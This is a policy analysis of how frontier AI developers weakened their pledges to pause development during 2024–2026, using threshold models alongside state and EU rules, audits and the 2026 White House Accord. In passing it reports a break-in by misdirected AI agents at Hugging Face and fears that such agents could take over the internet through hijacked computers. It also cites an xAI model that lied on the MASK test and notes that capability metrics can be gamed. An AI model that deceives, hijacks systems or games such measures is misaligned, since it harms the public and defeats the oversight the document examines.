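OpenAI provided the best evidence against a general collapse four months after Meta's change. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached the "Critical" level for hacking. A model at that level can, for instance, plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal. OpenAI said Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI stopped internal work that didn't meet its stricter security requirements and said it would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, as its framework required.

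Eleven days later, OpenAI described wider measures, which it attributed to the break-in and the early results from Astra. It had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for about two weeks on the latest models it was preparing for release. It used the time to tighten and test its research environments, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* (2026). Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, while smaller runs and evaluations continued.

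OpenAI also introduced monitoring that aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious activity, and made it mandatory for reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as its Sol model. The monitoring requires roughly 20% more computing. Liu (2026), in *OpenAI Suspends Frontier Model Training for Two Weeks*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, explains that this is a share of the computing used for the monitored work, so the increase in the company's total computing is a smaller percentage.

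OpenAI thus did much of what a pause commitment requires. It is classed as a defector here because of its competitor clause, but it did not use that clause. By then Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened their own pledges, so under a simple tipping model OpenAI would have faced more pressure to give way than at any earlier time.

The pause was also limited. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, still expected to release new models soon and said the delay would affect later ones. Liu reported that some people online wondered how outsiders could check that OpenAI had secured its systems, while others suspected that the pause was marketing or an excuse for a training run that had gone badly. Outsiders cannot rule this out, though the timing was awkward for a publicity exercise because OpenAI's operating loss had grown from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion in a quarter and some investors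 were disappointed that its revenue was growing much more slowly than Anthropic's.

The break-in probably made a pause more attractive. After a public failure, customers and officials watch a company more closely, and a second incident would harm it much more. In the formula, v had just risen sharply. The episode is good evidence that a closely watched company will sometimes stop, but weaker evidence of what OpenAI would have done if its models had seemed equally dangerous and nobody outside had noticed.

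In the same announcement, OpenAI acted on its pledge and said it would rewrite its framework, because the document largely dated from December 2023 and no longer suited the models it was building.

### Who could have followed whom

The order of defections depends on what counts as one. Under the rule used here, a developer defects when it first makes stopping optional or dependent on rivals. Someone with a more lenient standard might wait until the developer removes the general promise to stop. (The table leaves aside the narrow emergency clause in Anthropic's first policy.)

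| Developer | Made stopping optional or conditional | Removed the general promise |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | October 2024 | February 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | February 2025 | September 2025 |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | Had not done so by August 2026 |
| Meta | April 2026 | April 2026 |

Whichever dating is used, Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026 can't have caused most of the retreat, because Google DeepMind had already removed its promise and OpenAI had already made its own conditional. Only Meta's change came later, after six weeks. Meta may have taken Anthropic's decision as permission, as GovAI feared other companies would, but Meta's new framework contained detailed tests and threat scenarios that probably took longer than six weeks to prepare. The reviewer who said Anthropic had undermined safety frameworks "across the board" was judging evidence that ended 14 weeks after the change,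 which left other companies little time to respond.

Anthropic's competitor clause of October 2024 is more likely to have influenced others, since OpenAI adopted a similar one six months later. Many companies had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, so they may have copied the exception along with the rest. This would differ from the imitation Schelling described, because a company can copy a useful clause without responding to a rising share of defectors.

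No developer appears to have said that it weakened its pledge because a rival had weakened its own. Anthropic blamed the political climate, the uncertainty of its tests and the difficulty of acting alone. As with the insurers, the lack of such a statement is only weak evidence that developers did not imitate each other.

The formula predicts that less visible companies will move first if their pledges are equally burdensome. Of these four companies, the public judges OpenAI and Anthropic most directly on their conduct in AI, so Google DeepMind and Meta should have moved first. Instead, Anthropic was the first to make its promise conditional and Meta was the last. The second dating, in which Google DeepMind moved first and OpenAI held out, fits a little better, but Anthropic still moved before Meta.

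Differences in cost may explain the order better, because a pause commitment costs a company more as its models approach the danger threshold. Anthropic had to introduce ASL-3 protections in May 2025 and could expect stricter requirements later. The cost c, which is fixed in the formula, would then rise over time, and the most advanced developers may face the increase first. This could explain why a highly visible company moved early. However, this explanation is after the fact, and Meta had little chance to be among the first to weaken its framework because it published it only in February 2025.

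Shared events explain some of the timing. Google DeepMind published its second framework and Meta its first in February 2025, when the Seoul signatories were due to publish theirs before the summit in France. A new US administration, less interested in regulating AI, had taken office the month before. OpenAI's revision followed in April. But Anthropic's wider competitor clause came before the presidential election, so the change of government can't explain the whole sequence.

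A second cluster came in 2026, when Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind issued new frameworks within 52 days of one another. The Future of Life Institute notes that companies were publishing fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. Google DeepMind's April version expanded its treatment of misalignment, and Meta added loss of control as a category of risk. Shared deadlines would explain the timing even if no company copied another.

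The same deadlines may also have encouraged companies to weaken their promises. California requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, so breaking a promise, which once risked only embarrassment, can now lead to legal trouble. A company that doubts it would pause has a reason to delete the promise before anyone can enforce it. No company has given this as its motive, but it would explain how frameworks could become longer and more detailed while losing their most demanding commitment.

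The Future of Life Institute reports that all four companies had also once banned military uses of their AI and gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026, roughly the same period. The similar timing suggests that broader commercial and political pressure was weakening several kinds of promise at once, but it doesn't show whether the companies were also watching each other.

It took 18 months for all four companies to make stopping optional or conditional, with a year between the third and the fourth, so the change was not sudden. By comparison, the insurers' alliance lost 19 of its 30 members in about four months, and the distillers' ban ended eight months after Seagram's first commercial. Google DeepMind and Anthropic also retreated in stages, which looks more like erosion than a single decision to leave. The three removals, from September 2025 to April 2026, were closer together,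 plausibly because of the legal deadlines.

Four companies are too few to settle the question. They can defect in 24 possible orders, so a theory would have about a 4% chance of predicting the exact order by luck. If we also accept predictions that swap one neighbouring pair, the chance rises to about 17%. The defections can also be dated in two ways, which gives every theory a second chance to match. The order can rule out some specific claims, such as that Anthropic's 2026 rewrite started the retreat, but it can't measure how strongly the companies influenced one another.

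The record also leaves out some companies that would make useful comparisons. METR's comparison found that Microsoft and G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, had conditions for halting both development and deployment, but the Future of Life Institute didn't grade either. Both attract less attention for their conduct on frontier models than OpenAI or Anthropic do. If they have kept their promises while more visible companies retreated, that would count against the idea that visibility protects a pledge. If they have also weakened their promises, the dates would show whether they did so before or after the better-known companies.

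## Laws, audits and penalties that hold a firm to its pledge

In the six-developer example, public blame was the only penalty for breaking a pledge, and it weakens as more companies break theirs. But a court can fine the sixth company to break its pledge as heavily as the first.

Suppose a law adds a penalty of 2 for breaking a pledge, which raises p in the threshold formula by 2. L + v is 10 for each developer, so every threshold rises by 2/10, or 0.2.

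| Developer | Threshold without the penalty | Threshold with it | Pledges that survive if only this developer faces the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.1 | 0.1 | 6 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 5 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.5 | 4 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.7 | 3 |
| E | 0.7 | 0.9 | 2 |
| F | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1 |

If all six firms face the penalty, A no longer drops its pledge first, so no firm does. If something else, such as a new owner, makes A drop its pledge, B sees that 0.2 of its peers have dropped theirs. That is below B's new threshold of 0.3, so B keeps its pledge.

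Stopping the first company from dropping its pledge matters far more than stopping the last. A penalty on A alone would save all six pledges, but the same penalty on F alone would save only F's, because the other five companies would already have dropped theirs. Legislators can't tell in advance which company is A, so the penalty has to apply to all six. The other five might then keep their pledges even if A defected, whereas they would all follow A if it alone faced a penalty.

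The penalty protects the group less well against the loss of a committed member. If F dropped its pledge for reasons of its own, the share of defectors among A's peers would be 0.2, above A's threshold of 0.1. A would follow, and then B, C, D and E. A penalty of 3 would prevent this by raising A's threshold to 0.2.

### What the rules require

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties fall on large frontier developers, meaning companies that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and had over $500 million in revenue the year before. Each must publish a safety framework and comply with it. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an online copy of the law, lists ten subjects the framework must cover, such as how the company sets danger thresholds, applies safeguards and protects unreleased model weights. The company decides its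 own rules on each subject, so a framework can satisfy the law without promising to stop anything.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers the same ten subjects but requires the company to describe its approach "in detail". A new state office can also demand further reports. The office could make frameworks more informative, but the Act doesn't direct it to set safety standards.

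The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) has nearly the same list. Its framework requirement starts in 2028, along with a yearly independent audit that neither of the other states requires.

The European Union regulates the content more closely. Its AI Act imposes duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice offers them one way to show that they comply. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires a signatory's framework to define tiers of risk, the safeguards for each tier and the criteria for calling a risk acceptable. Before a signatory puts a model on the market, it must decide whether the risks are acceptable. If they are not, it must add safeguards and assess the model again. This comes close to a promise not to release an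 unsafe model, but each signatory writes its own criteria for acceptable risk.

According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the code, and xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Meta is not listed as a signatory. Companies that haven't signed must still comply with the AI Act, but they can show that they comply in other ways.

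| Rules | Who decides the content of the framework | Outside check | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, from 2026 | The company, on ten required subjects | No required audit | $1 million per violation |
| New York, from 2027 | The company, on the same subjects "in detail" | No required audit | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois, from 2028 | The company, on the same subjects | Yearly independent audit | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
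| EU code, safety chapter | The code sets the parts and demands state-of-the-art methods; the company sets its risk limits | The EU's AI Office receives the full text | Set by the AI Act, not by the code |

### The size of the fines

Both of the earlier state laws originally had larger penalties. California legislators cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million before passing the bill, according to a California Legislature analysis. New York's original limits were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

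$1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. Anthropic's revenue was reportedly nearing $20 billion a year when Gallagher wrote *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* in 2026 for the Midas Project, a watchdog group. A company with revenue of $20 billion takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes.

In the six-developer example, suppose one unit is $100 million, so keeping the pledge costs A $300 million. A $1 million fine is then 0.01 units and raises A's threshold from −0.1 to −0.099. A penalty would have to be at least $100 million to stop A from moving first.

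The penalty can go beyond a single fine, however, because a developer may commit several violations at once and customers would find a court judgment harder to dismiss than a critic's accusation. The state laws probably deter breaches more through embarrassment than through fines.

The EU can impose much larger fines. Article 101 of the AI Act allows up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to $1.5 billion. The Commission can also demand information and recall models. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) gave 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement.

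### Changing the text instead of breaking it

The state laws penalise a developer for breaking its framework, but the developer can avoid the penalty by changing the framework first. It doesn't need anyone's approval, though in all three states it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days of a material change.

In the formula, p is then 2 for a company that breaks its promise and 0 for one that deletes it. Developer A deletes its promise, and the original cascade runs through all six developers without anyone breaking the law. SB 53 was already in force when Meta dropped its promise to stop, and the law allowed it. The duty to justify a change does make it harder to delete a promise quietly, so deleting one draws slightly more public blame.

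Only the EU code limits the direction in which developers can change their frameworks. Signatories must keep them "at least state-of-the-art", explain each update in a changelog and give the AI Office the updated text. This could work as a competitor clause in reverse, because a developer would have to compare itself with the most careful company instead of the most careless. If five companies' safeguards scored 8, 8, 8, 8 and 2, the benchmark would be 8 instead of 2. But if all the careful companies weakened their safeguards together, the state of the art might fall too, unless the AI Office judged it by what is technically possible.

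A developer can also write one document for the law and another for the public. Gallagher criticizes Anthropic for doing this. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and shortly before the law took effect, it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it instead of submitting its Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher describes the new document as much thinner, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. The detailed promises stayed in the voluntary policy, which the state can't enforce as a framework.

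When Anthropic dropped the pause, its leaders gave their best-known reasons for avoiding firm commitments. They argued that such commitments tempt a company to find its models harmless and bind it while competitors are "blazing ahead", as chief scientist Jared Kaplan told TIME. Both reasons are stronger when a state can enforce the commitments. A company that risks a fine for missing an ambitious target will tend to leave such targets out of the enforceable document, but it can still publish them in a separate one.

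That defence is weaker because Anthropic removed the firm commitment to pause from its voluntary policy two months later. SB 53 still partly covers voluntary policies, because it also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk. A developer that falsely claimed to be following its voluntary policy could therefore be fined.

### What an auditor can check

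Even when a promise is in the enforceable text, someone has to interpret it. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it classed as "High" in hacking ability. Critics said the company's framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and said it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also act on their own for long periods. Two outside analysts, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, found the wording clear.

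xAI had a similar dispute over a number. By Gallagher's account, its framework of August 2025 barred the release of any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%, arguing that the limit didn't apply to a model meant for coding. As Gallagher points out, no independent body exists to settle such questions before a release.

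The Illinois audits will partly fill this gap. The auditor sees unredacted documents, reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and an auditor that hopes to be rehired has some reason to be lenient. In *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), Latham & Watkins expects few firms to qualify at first, because financial auditors may know little about AI safety and safety researchers may never have done a formal audit.

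Audits matter most for breaches that outsiders would otherwise miss. If A breaks its pledge in secret, it loses 2 from blame and 2 from the penalty only if someone finds out. Keeping the pledge lowers its payoff by 3, so the chance of discovery must be at least 75% to deter it.

An Illinois auditor tests whether a company has followed the law and its own framework, not whether the framework is good enough. Gallagher expects Anthropic would pass an audit against its compliance framework, because the company designed the framework to be easy to follow. Under *The Frontier Act*, a bill from US Representative Trahan's office, licensed private bodies would judge whether a very large developer's framework was adequate. Gallagher compares the idea to accounting, where an independent board writes the standards that companies must meet and a federal regulator oversees the board.

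Gallagher acknowledges that the policy analyst Dean Ball disagrees. Ball thinks the technology changes too fast for officials to write good standards, so SB 53's lack of detail is arguably a strength. His argument is stronger against fixed technical rules than against outside judgment of each company's own rules, which could change as quickly as the models do. But an outside reviewer would need enough expertise to disagree with the developers, and CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) shows that California gave up even the milder idea of auditing compliance, which an earlier draft required yearly from 2030.

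### Penalising only those who promise

A legislature could instead penalise all risk-taking, whether or not a company had promised to avoid it. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) compares the two approaches. In its model, two teams race for a large prize. A team can take precautions, which cost money and limit its speed to 1, or skip them and move at a higher speed, s. The faster team wins the prize, and equally fast teams share it. If the winner skipped precautions, it loses everything with probability d.

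When the prize dwarfs everything else, two safe teams each earn 1/2 per unit of time, measured in prizes. Two risky teams each earn s(1 − d)/2, because they finish sooner but may lose it all. Safety is therefore better for the pair if

d > 1 − 1/s.

But a risky team facing a safe one earns s(1 − d), while the safe team gets nothing. Adding up what each choice earns against both kinds of rival gives 1/2 for safety and 3s(1 − d)/2 for risk, so safety spreads by itself only if

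d > 1 − 1/(3s).

With s at 1.5, the two boundaries are 33% and 78%. Between them, teams take risks although both would do better if neither did.

Han and colleagues calculated how behaviour would spread among 100 teams that tend to copy the more successful ones. Under general sanctions, any team that skips precautions loses speed. Under sanctioned commitments, two teams can first agree to be safe, and only a team that breaks the agreement loses speed, so a team that refuses to agree can take risks without penalty.

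Sanctioning only the pledge-breakers did better than general sanctions in two situations. Below 33%, general sanctions that hurt the target a lot and the punisher little suppressed risk-taking that would have benefited both teams, whereas under commitments the risk-takers didn't sign and so weren't sanctioned. In much of the range between the boundaries, commitments led to more safety than general sanctions when punishing a rival also hurt the punisher a lot. Signatories in the model drop their precautions if the other team won't sign, so refusing gives a team no head start. The safety results were similar when signatories stayed safe regardless.

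The low-risk result depends on the model's assumption that a disaster destroys only the risk-taker's own gains. Under that assumption, a 30% chance of disaster can still be good for the group. If a disaster also hurt the public, risk-taking would be acceptable over a narrower range, and the argument for letting companies opt out would be weaker.

The model also assumes that every breach is detected. In one set of results, the sanction cuts a cheating team's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, half the speed of an honest team. If inspectors caught the cheating team in only 40% of rounds, its average speed would be 1.5 − 0.4 = 1.1, and it would still beat the honest team.

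Real sanctions are also weaker than those in the race model in other ways. A $1 million fine would hardly slow a frontier developer, though the EU's power to recall an AI model might. The state laws let a developer rewrite its agreement halfway through the race, which a team in the race model can't do.

### When the legal minimum becomes the norm

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the EU's safety chapter as a "minimum standard of practice" that may shape expectations worldwide. But a developer that drops from a demanding pledge to the legal minimum can truthfully say it obeys the law, and may attract less blame than if no law existed.

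The usual reply, that a partial collapse is better than a complete one, is right if all six pledges would otherwise have collapsed. Suppose a full pledge scores 8 for safety, the legal minimum 3 and no pledge 0. The law then raises the total for all six from 0 to 18.

A legal minimum can fail if the collapse would have stopped early without it. In the version of the example with a lower cost for B, only A defected and the other five stayed at 8, for a total of 40. If legal cover reduces the blame each developer would face by 1.5, the thresholds of B and C fall from 0.3 to about 0.18, which is below the share of their peers that have defected (0.2). B and C then drop to the minimum, the others follow, and the total falls to 18.

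However, the total score may be the wrong test. If a single careless developer could cause a catastrophe, six developers that each score 3 might be safer than five that score 8 and one that scores 0. A minimum also limits how far a careless company can lower its standards, and therefore how far its rivals can relax their own pledges under their competitor clauses.

The three state laws set no minimum for the pause commitment. They require a developer to describe how it reviews safeguards before releasing a model, but not to promise to delay the release until those safeguards are in place. The closest thing to a legal minimum is the procedure for unacceptable risks in the EU code, which Meta has not signed.

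## How a weakened pledge can be rebuilt

In a threshold model, pledges can recover in the same way that they collapsed. A developer that dropped its pledge because too many rivals had dropped theirs may renew it if enough of them renew theirs. Each renewal lowers the share of defectors that the others see, which can lead more of them to renew. But recovery is harder than prevention because of hysteresis, meaning that a developer needs to see more rivals keeping the pledge to rejoin than it needed to stay.

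### After all six have defected

In the original six-developer example, with no legal penalty, a cut of about 1 in B's fixed cost would have stopped the collapse at A. Once all six have defected, the same cut has no effect, because the share of defectors B sees is now 1.

Bringing B back by itself would require cutting its fixed cost by about 9. That cost is only 3, so somebody would have to pay B to keep its pledge. Starting with F, the most willing of the six, is cheaper. A payment of about 1 brings F back, and the same amount is then enough for E, D, C and B in turn. The total is about 5, compared with 1 for prevention. Most of these payments can stop once the five are back, but B's has to continue as long as A stays out.

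Now suppose nobody is paying, but B's fixed cost has fallen permanently from 3 to 1, so that B and C both have a threshold of 0.3. The group then has two stable outcomes, one with only A out and one with all six out. The table starts with all six out and shows what happens if some of them return together.

| Developers that return | Share of their peers still out | Who regrets returning | Who else now wants to return |
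|---|---|---|---|
| F | 1.0 | F | Nobody |
| E, F | 0.8 | E | Nobody |
| D, E, F | 0.6 | D | Nobody |
| C, D, E, F | 0.4 | C | B |
| B, C, D, E, F | 0.2 | Nobody | Nobody |

If three or fewer developers return, one soon leaves again and any others follow. Four are enough only if C waits for B to join, while five can stay without anyone having to wait. If B's cost were still 3, even five would not be enough, because B would leave again just because A was absent, and the others would follow.

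The right developer could restore the other pledges by returning alone and accepting losses for a while. If C returns and stays, F follows, then E, D and B, one in each period. C loses 7 in the first period, then 5, 3 and 1, and afterwards gains 1 per period, so it needs another 16 periods to recover its losses. F would lose much less by returning first, but nobody would follow it. The developers that would lose least by returning first have the least influence here, because the others are less willing to return than they are.

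More public attention to individual companies can't start a recovery in this formula, because blame is zero when nobody has a pledge. Pressure on the whole industry, such as a credible threat of harsh legislation, can start one because it doesn't shrink as the number of defectors grows. If that pressure is worth 2 to every developer in the original example, F's threshold rises to 1.1 and F returns even though no other developer has a pledge. E, D, C, B and finally A then follow in a cascade.

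### How large a minority has to be

Laboratory experiments suggest that a fairly small minority can change what a whole group does. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), the sociologist Damon Centola and colleagues studied ten online groups of 20 to 30 people. In each round, randomly paired members saw a picture of a face and earned money if they gave it the same name. After a group had settled on a name, people working with the researchers began to insist on a different one. They failed when they made up less than about 25% of the group and succeeded otherwise.

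Two companies may not be enough to rebuild the pledge, even though they make up more than a quarter of the six developers. Neither name in the experiment was more expensive to use than the other, whereas a pause commitment costs money even when everyone keeps it. The committed minority also had no stake in the outcome, while real companies in C's position would have to bear the losses themselves.

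In *Predicting social tipping and norm change in controlled experiments* (2021), the economists James Andreoni, Nikos Nikiforakis and Simon Siegenthaler tested a situation closer to that of a group stuck with a bad norm. Members' preferences gradually moved away from the established choice, but anyone who abandoned it paid a penalty for failing to match the others. A threshold model correctly predicted in 96% of cases whether a group would give up a norm that had become harmful. Many groups kept such norms. Letting members set the penalty themselves did not prevent this, because they set it too high. Most groups abandoned the norm when the researchers helped them reach a common understanding of the benefits of change.

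That experiment is much better evidence for threshold models than the Korean family planning data. However, the researchers set the payoffs and so knew roughly where the thresholds were, while nobody knows where they are for AI developers. Each group's members also counted equally, so the experiment can't show what happens when one company has half the market.

It may help to choose a promise that companies will want to keep once others do. *Tipping versus Cooperating to Supply a Public Good* (2017), by the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg, describes an experiment on this choice. Participants could play a prisoner's dilemma, which offered larger gains if everyone cooperated, or a tipping game, in which contributing was worthwhile if enough others contributed. Developers face a similar trade-off between a pause commitment, which would do more if everyone kept it, and a modest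 common standard, which each would have less reason to break. Their choice is harder because the same promise may be a prisoner's dilemma for a company under heavy competitive pressure and a tipping game for a richer one.

All three experiments used human participants. *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) studied populations of AI agents, each run by a language model. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents tried to pick the same word, relying on a short memory of earlier rounds. A committed group always used its own word. The researchers calculated how big that group had to be to tip the population, for every pair of words from a set of eight. They used a mathematical model of large populations, which they checked against simulations.

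The share of committed agents needed to change a group's convention depended heavily on the direction of change. In populations built on one DeepSeek model, 3% of the agents could move everyone from one word to another, but the reverse change took more than 63%. For another pair, the figures were 21% and 29%. Some changes happened without any committed agents, and others were impossible however many there were. This asymmetry comes from the agents' collective preference for certain words, so it is a separate obstacle from hysteresis, which can occur even if the group likes both options equally. Developers probably have a similar preference, because dropping a pledge saves them money.

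Flint and colleagues also found that a population can sometimes switch to a new word more easily by adopting an intermediate one first, though fewer than 10% of the routes with one intermediate word needed a smaller total committed share than the direct change. They mention a human study in which an intermediate practice helped people leave an old norm but risked becoming entrenched. For AI developers, outside audits could be such a practice. Audits might make a pause commitment easier to adopt later, or companies might adopt audits and go no further.

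The results for large populations can't be applied directly to six companies. In small groups, the required share varied considerably from run to run. The agents also risked only a failed match, and they couldn't bargain, form alliances or read one another's contracts.

### Nine hours in September

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the leaders of four frontier developers endorsed slower AI development within nine hours of one another on 12 September 2026. Dario Amodei of Anthropic published a 3,800-word essay at 10 a.m. Washington time. An hour later, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) wrote that "Dario is right." OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. At 7 p.m., Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the essay's direction was correct but the details needed work.

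They were agreeing to less than a pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe and to let outsiders confirm it, but said this did not mean halting training or technical progress. He had changed his mind about speed because AI had begun to accelerate its own development and because the break-in at Hugging Face had shown what a group of misdirected AI agents could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

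The day looks like an upward cascade, and the later three responded to Amodei by name. The order is odd, though, because in the six-developer example the most willing return first and the most reluctant last. Musk came second, although he had pointedly stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls to slow down. Hassabis came last, although he had said in January that he would probably support a pause if every competitor joined. A few hours' difference may reflect only when each man read the essay, so the order is weak evidence for or against a cascade.

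Political pressure that fell on every company, whatever its rivals did, explains more of the companies' agreement on safety. The congressional elections were 51 days away, legislators were asking to stay in session to act on AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to make the most advanced AI illegal. An Anthropic researcher had just resigned with a dire public warning, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others.

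Some of the companies had started to act before Amodei's essay appeared. The day before, Altman had told Fortune that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Rubio-Licht (2026) reported in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were already discussing an industry body to test models before release, which Hassabis had proposed in July. The essay therefore probably determined the timing of the other endorsements more than the opinions behind them.

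The endorsements may also have been cheap talk, the economists' term for statements that require no sacrifice from the speaker and bind nobody. A developer that planned to race would gain if the others slowed down, so it had as much reason to endorse the essay as a sincere developer did. That evening David Sacks, an informal ally of the White House on AI and a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He said that if they didn't, their words were a bid for favourable regulation or an election-season trick.

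Even non-binding statements can help if companies are holding back mainly because they misjudge one another. In experiments by Andreoni and colleagues, stuck groups changed once members understood that change would benefit them. After 12 September, no leader could plausibly tell a board that every rival opposed slowing down. But the endorsements showed only what the leaders were willing to say, not how much revenue any of them would give up or how many rivals would have to slow down first.

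### From endorsements to dated promises

Amodei's plan had one part that a company could carry out alone. Each developer would give a team of outside evaluators continuing access like that of its own employees, including badges, offices and company laptops. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately. According to ABC News, Altman called the idea great and said OpenAI would do the same.

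Embedded evaluators separate sincere from insincere companies better than endorsements do, because they are a minor burden for a developer that keeps its promises but a serious risk for one that secretly breaks them. Amodei compares them with the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. However, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers alone can't change companies' behaviour. Somebody must also set standards for measurement, tell the right people when a model fails and make the company fix the problem.

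Seventeen days after the endorsements, six companies signed the White House Accord. Its terms have four layers, according to Mascellino. A company must control its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and an internal team must check that the controls work. An outside auditor or evaluator must then assess them, and an independent board committee must oversee the whole process and ensure that the company fixes any problems. None of these layers requires a developer to slow down or stop, so a company can comply in full without restoring its pause commitment. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism.

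The signatories disagreed less about the Accord's purpose than the people around them did. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, like Amodei, called it a start. Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, which Basu read as treating the job as done. If the government and the public also think the job is done, the Accord could become an entrenched halfway practice, the risk raised in the human study.

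The Accord had no deadlines at first. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the government's AI task force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period for working out how the government should handle AI. That period ends in mid-February 2027. On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on deadlines, according to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce how it will introduce the controls. By 31 January it is to have minimum internal standards in place. The companies will only "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by then, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

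As of early December, none of these deadlines has passed. Anthropic has the best claim to have already acted. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote in November that embedded evaluators had begun work at the company. This is still Anthropic's own account, and the arrangement will be more convincing once the evaluators publish findings that embarrass the company.

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went beyond auditing and proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The limits would rise over time, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. This resembles the if-then structure of the original safety frameworks, except that all the companies would have the same limits.

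Companies that agree on a shared limit also need to agree on how to measure it. OpenAI suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is on average as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options, so a lower figure means better prediction. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Such training can make a model better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting text, so a company could stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous.

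| Date in 2026 | Step | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September | Four leaders endorse slower development | Only what they said |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the Accord | The signatures; the terms had no dates |
| By November | Evaluators start work at Anthropic | The company's account, until the evaluators publish their own |
| 30 November | OpenAI proposes shared capability limits | The proposal; no limit is in force |
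| 3 December | The six companies accept deadlines | Whether each company meets them |
| 4 December | Anthropic publishes its perplexity figures | One disputed measure of capability |

The steps became more specific over twelve weeks, and companies answered one another's proposals with new ones. But none of the steps restored the pledge that had collapsed, and the companies are building a different, less demanding one. In his November essay, Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, though he said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

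### Waiting for everyone to join

A developer can avoid the losses of going first by signing a pledge that takes effect only when enough others have signed. In the example where C lost 16 by returning alone, C could sign such a pledge and lose nothing while waiting for others to sign.

Requiring every developer to sign the pledge prevents free riding. Suppose again that each developer suffers a harm H of 4 in every year when nobody has a pledge. If the pledge needs all six signatures, A gains by signing, because it loses 3 by keeping the pledge but 4 if it refuses and leaves everybody without one. If five signatures are enough, A does better by letting the other five sign, because it then loses only 2, from blame.

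Requiring every company to sign also gives each one a veto. If keeping the pledge costs A 5 instead of 3, A refuses and nobody is bound. Under a five-signature rule, and with B's fixed cost at 1, the other five would go ahead, because even C, whose cost of 3 is the highest among them, would avoid a harm of 4. A rule that needs everyone therefore works only when the most reluctant company is just slightly reluctant. Nobody can tell in advance how reluctant a company is, since one that hopes for concessions has reason to exaggerate.

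Amodei's three steps partly avoid the problem because they need different numbers of participants. A company can take the first step, admitting evaluators, on its own. The second, limiting the pace of progress, needs the developers in democratic countries to act together, with help from their governments. The third also needs an agreement with authoritarian governments. Progress on the easy first step doesn't depend on the harder ones, but it doesn't show that companies will take them.

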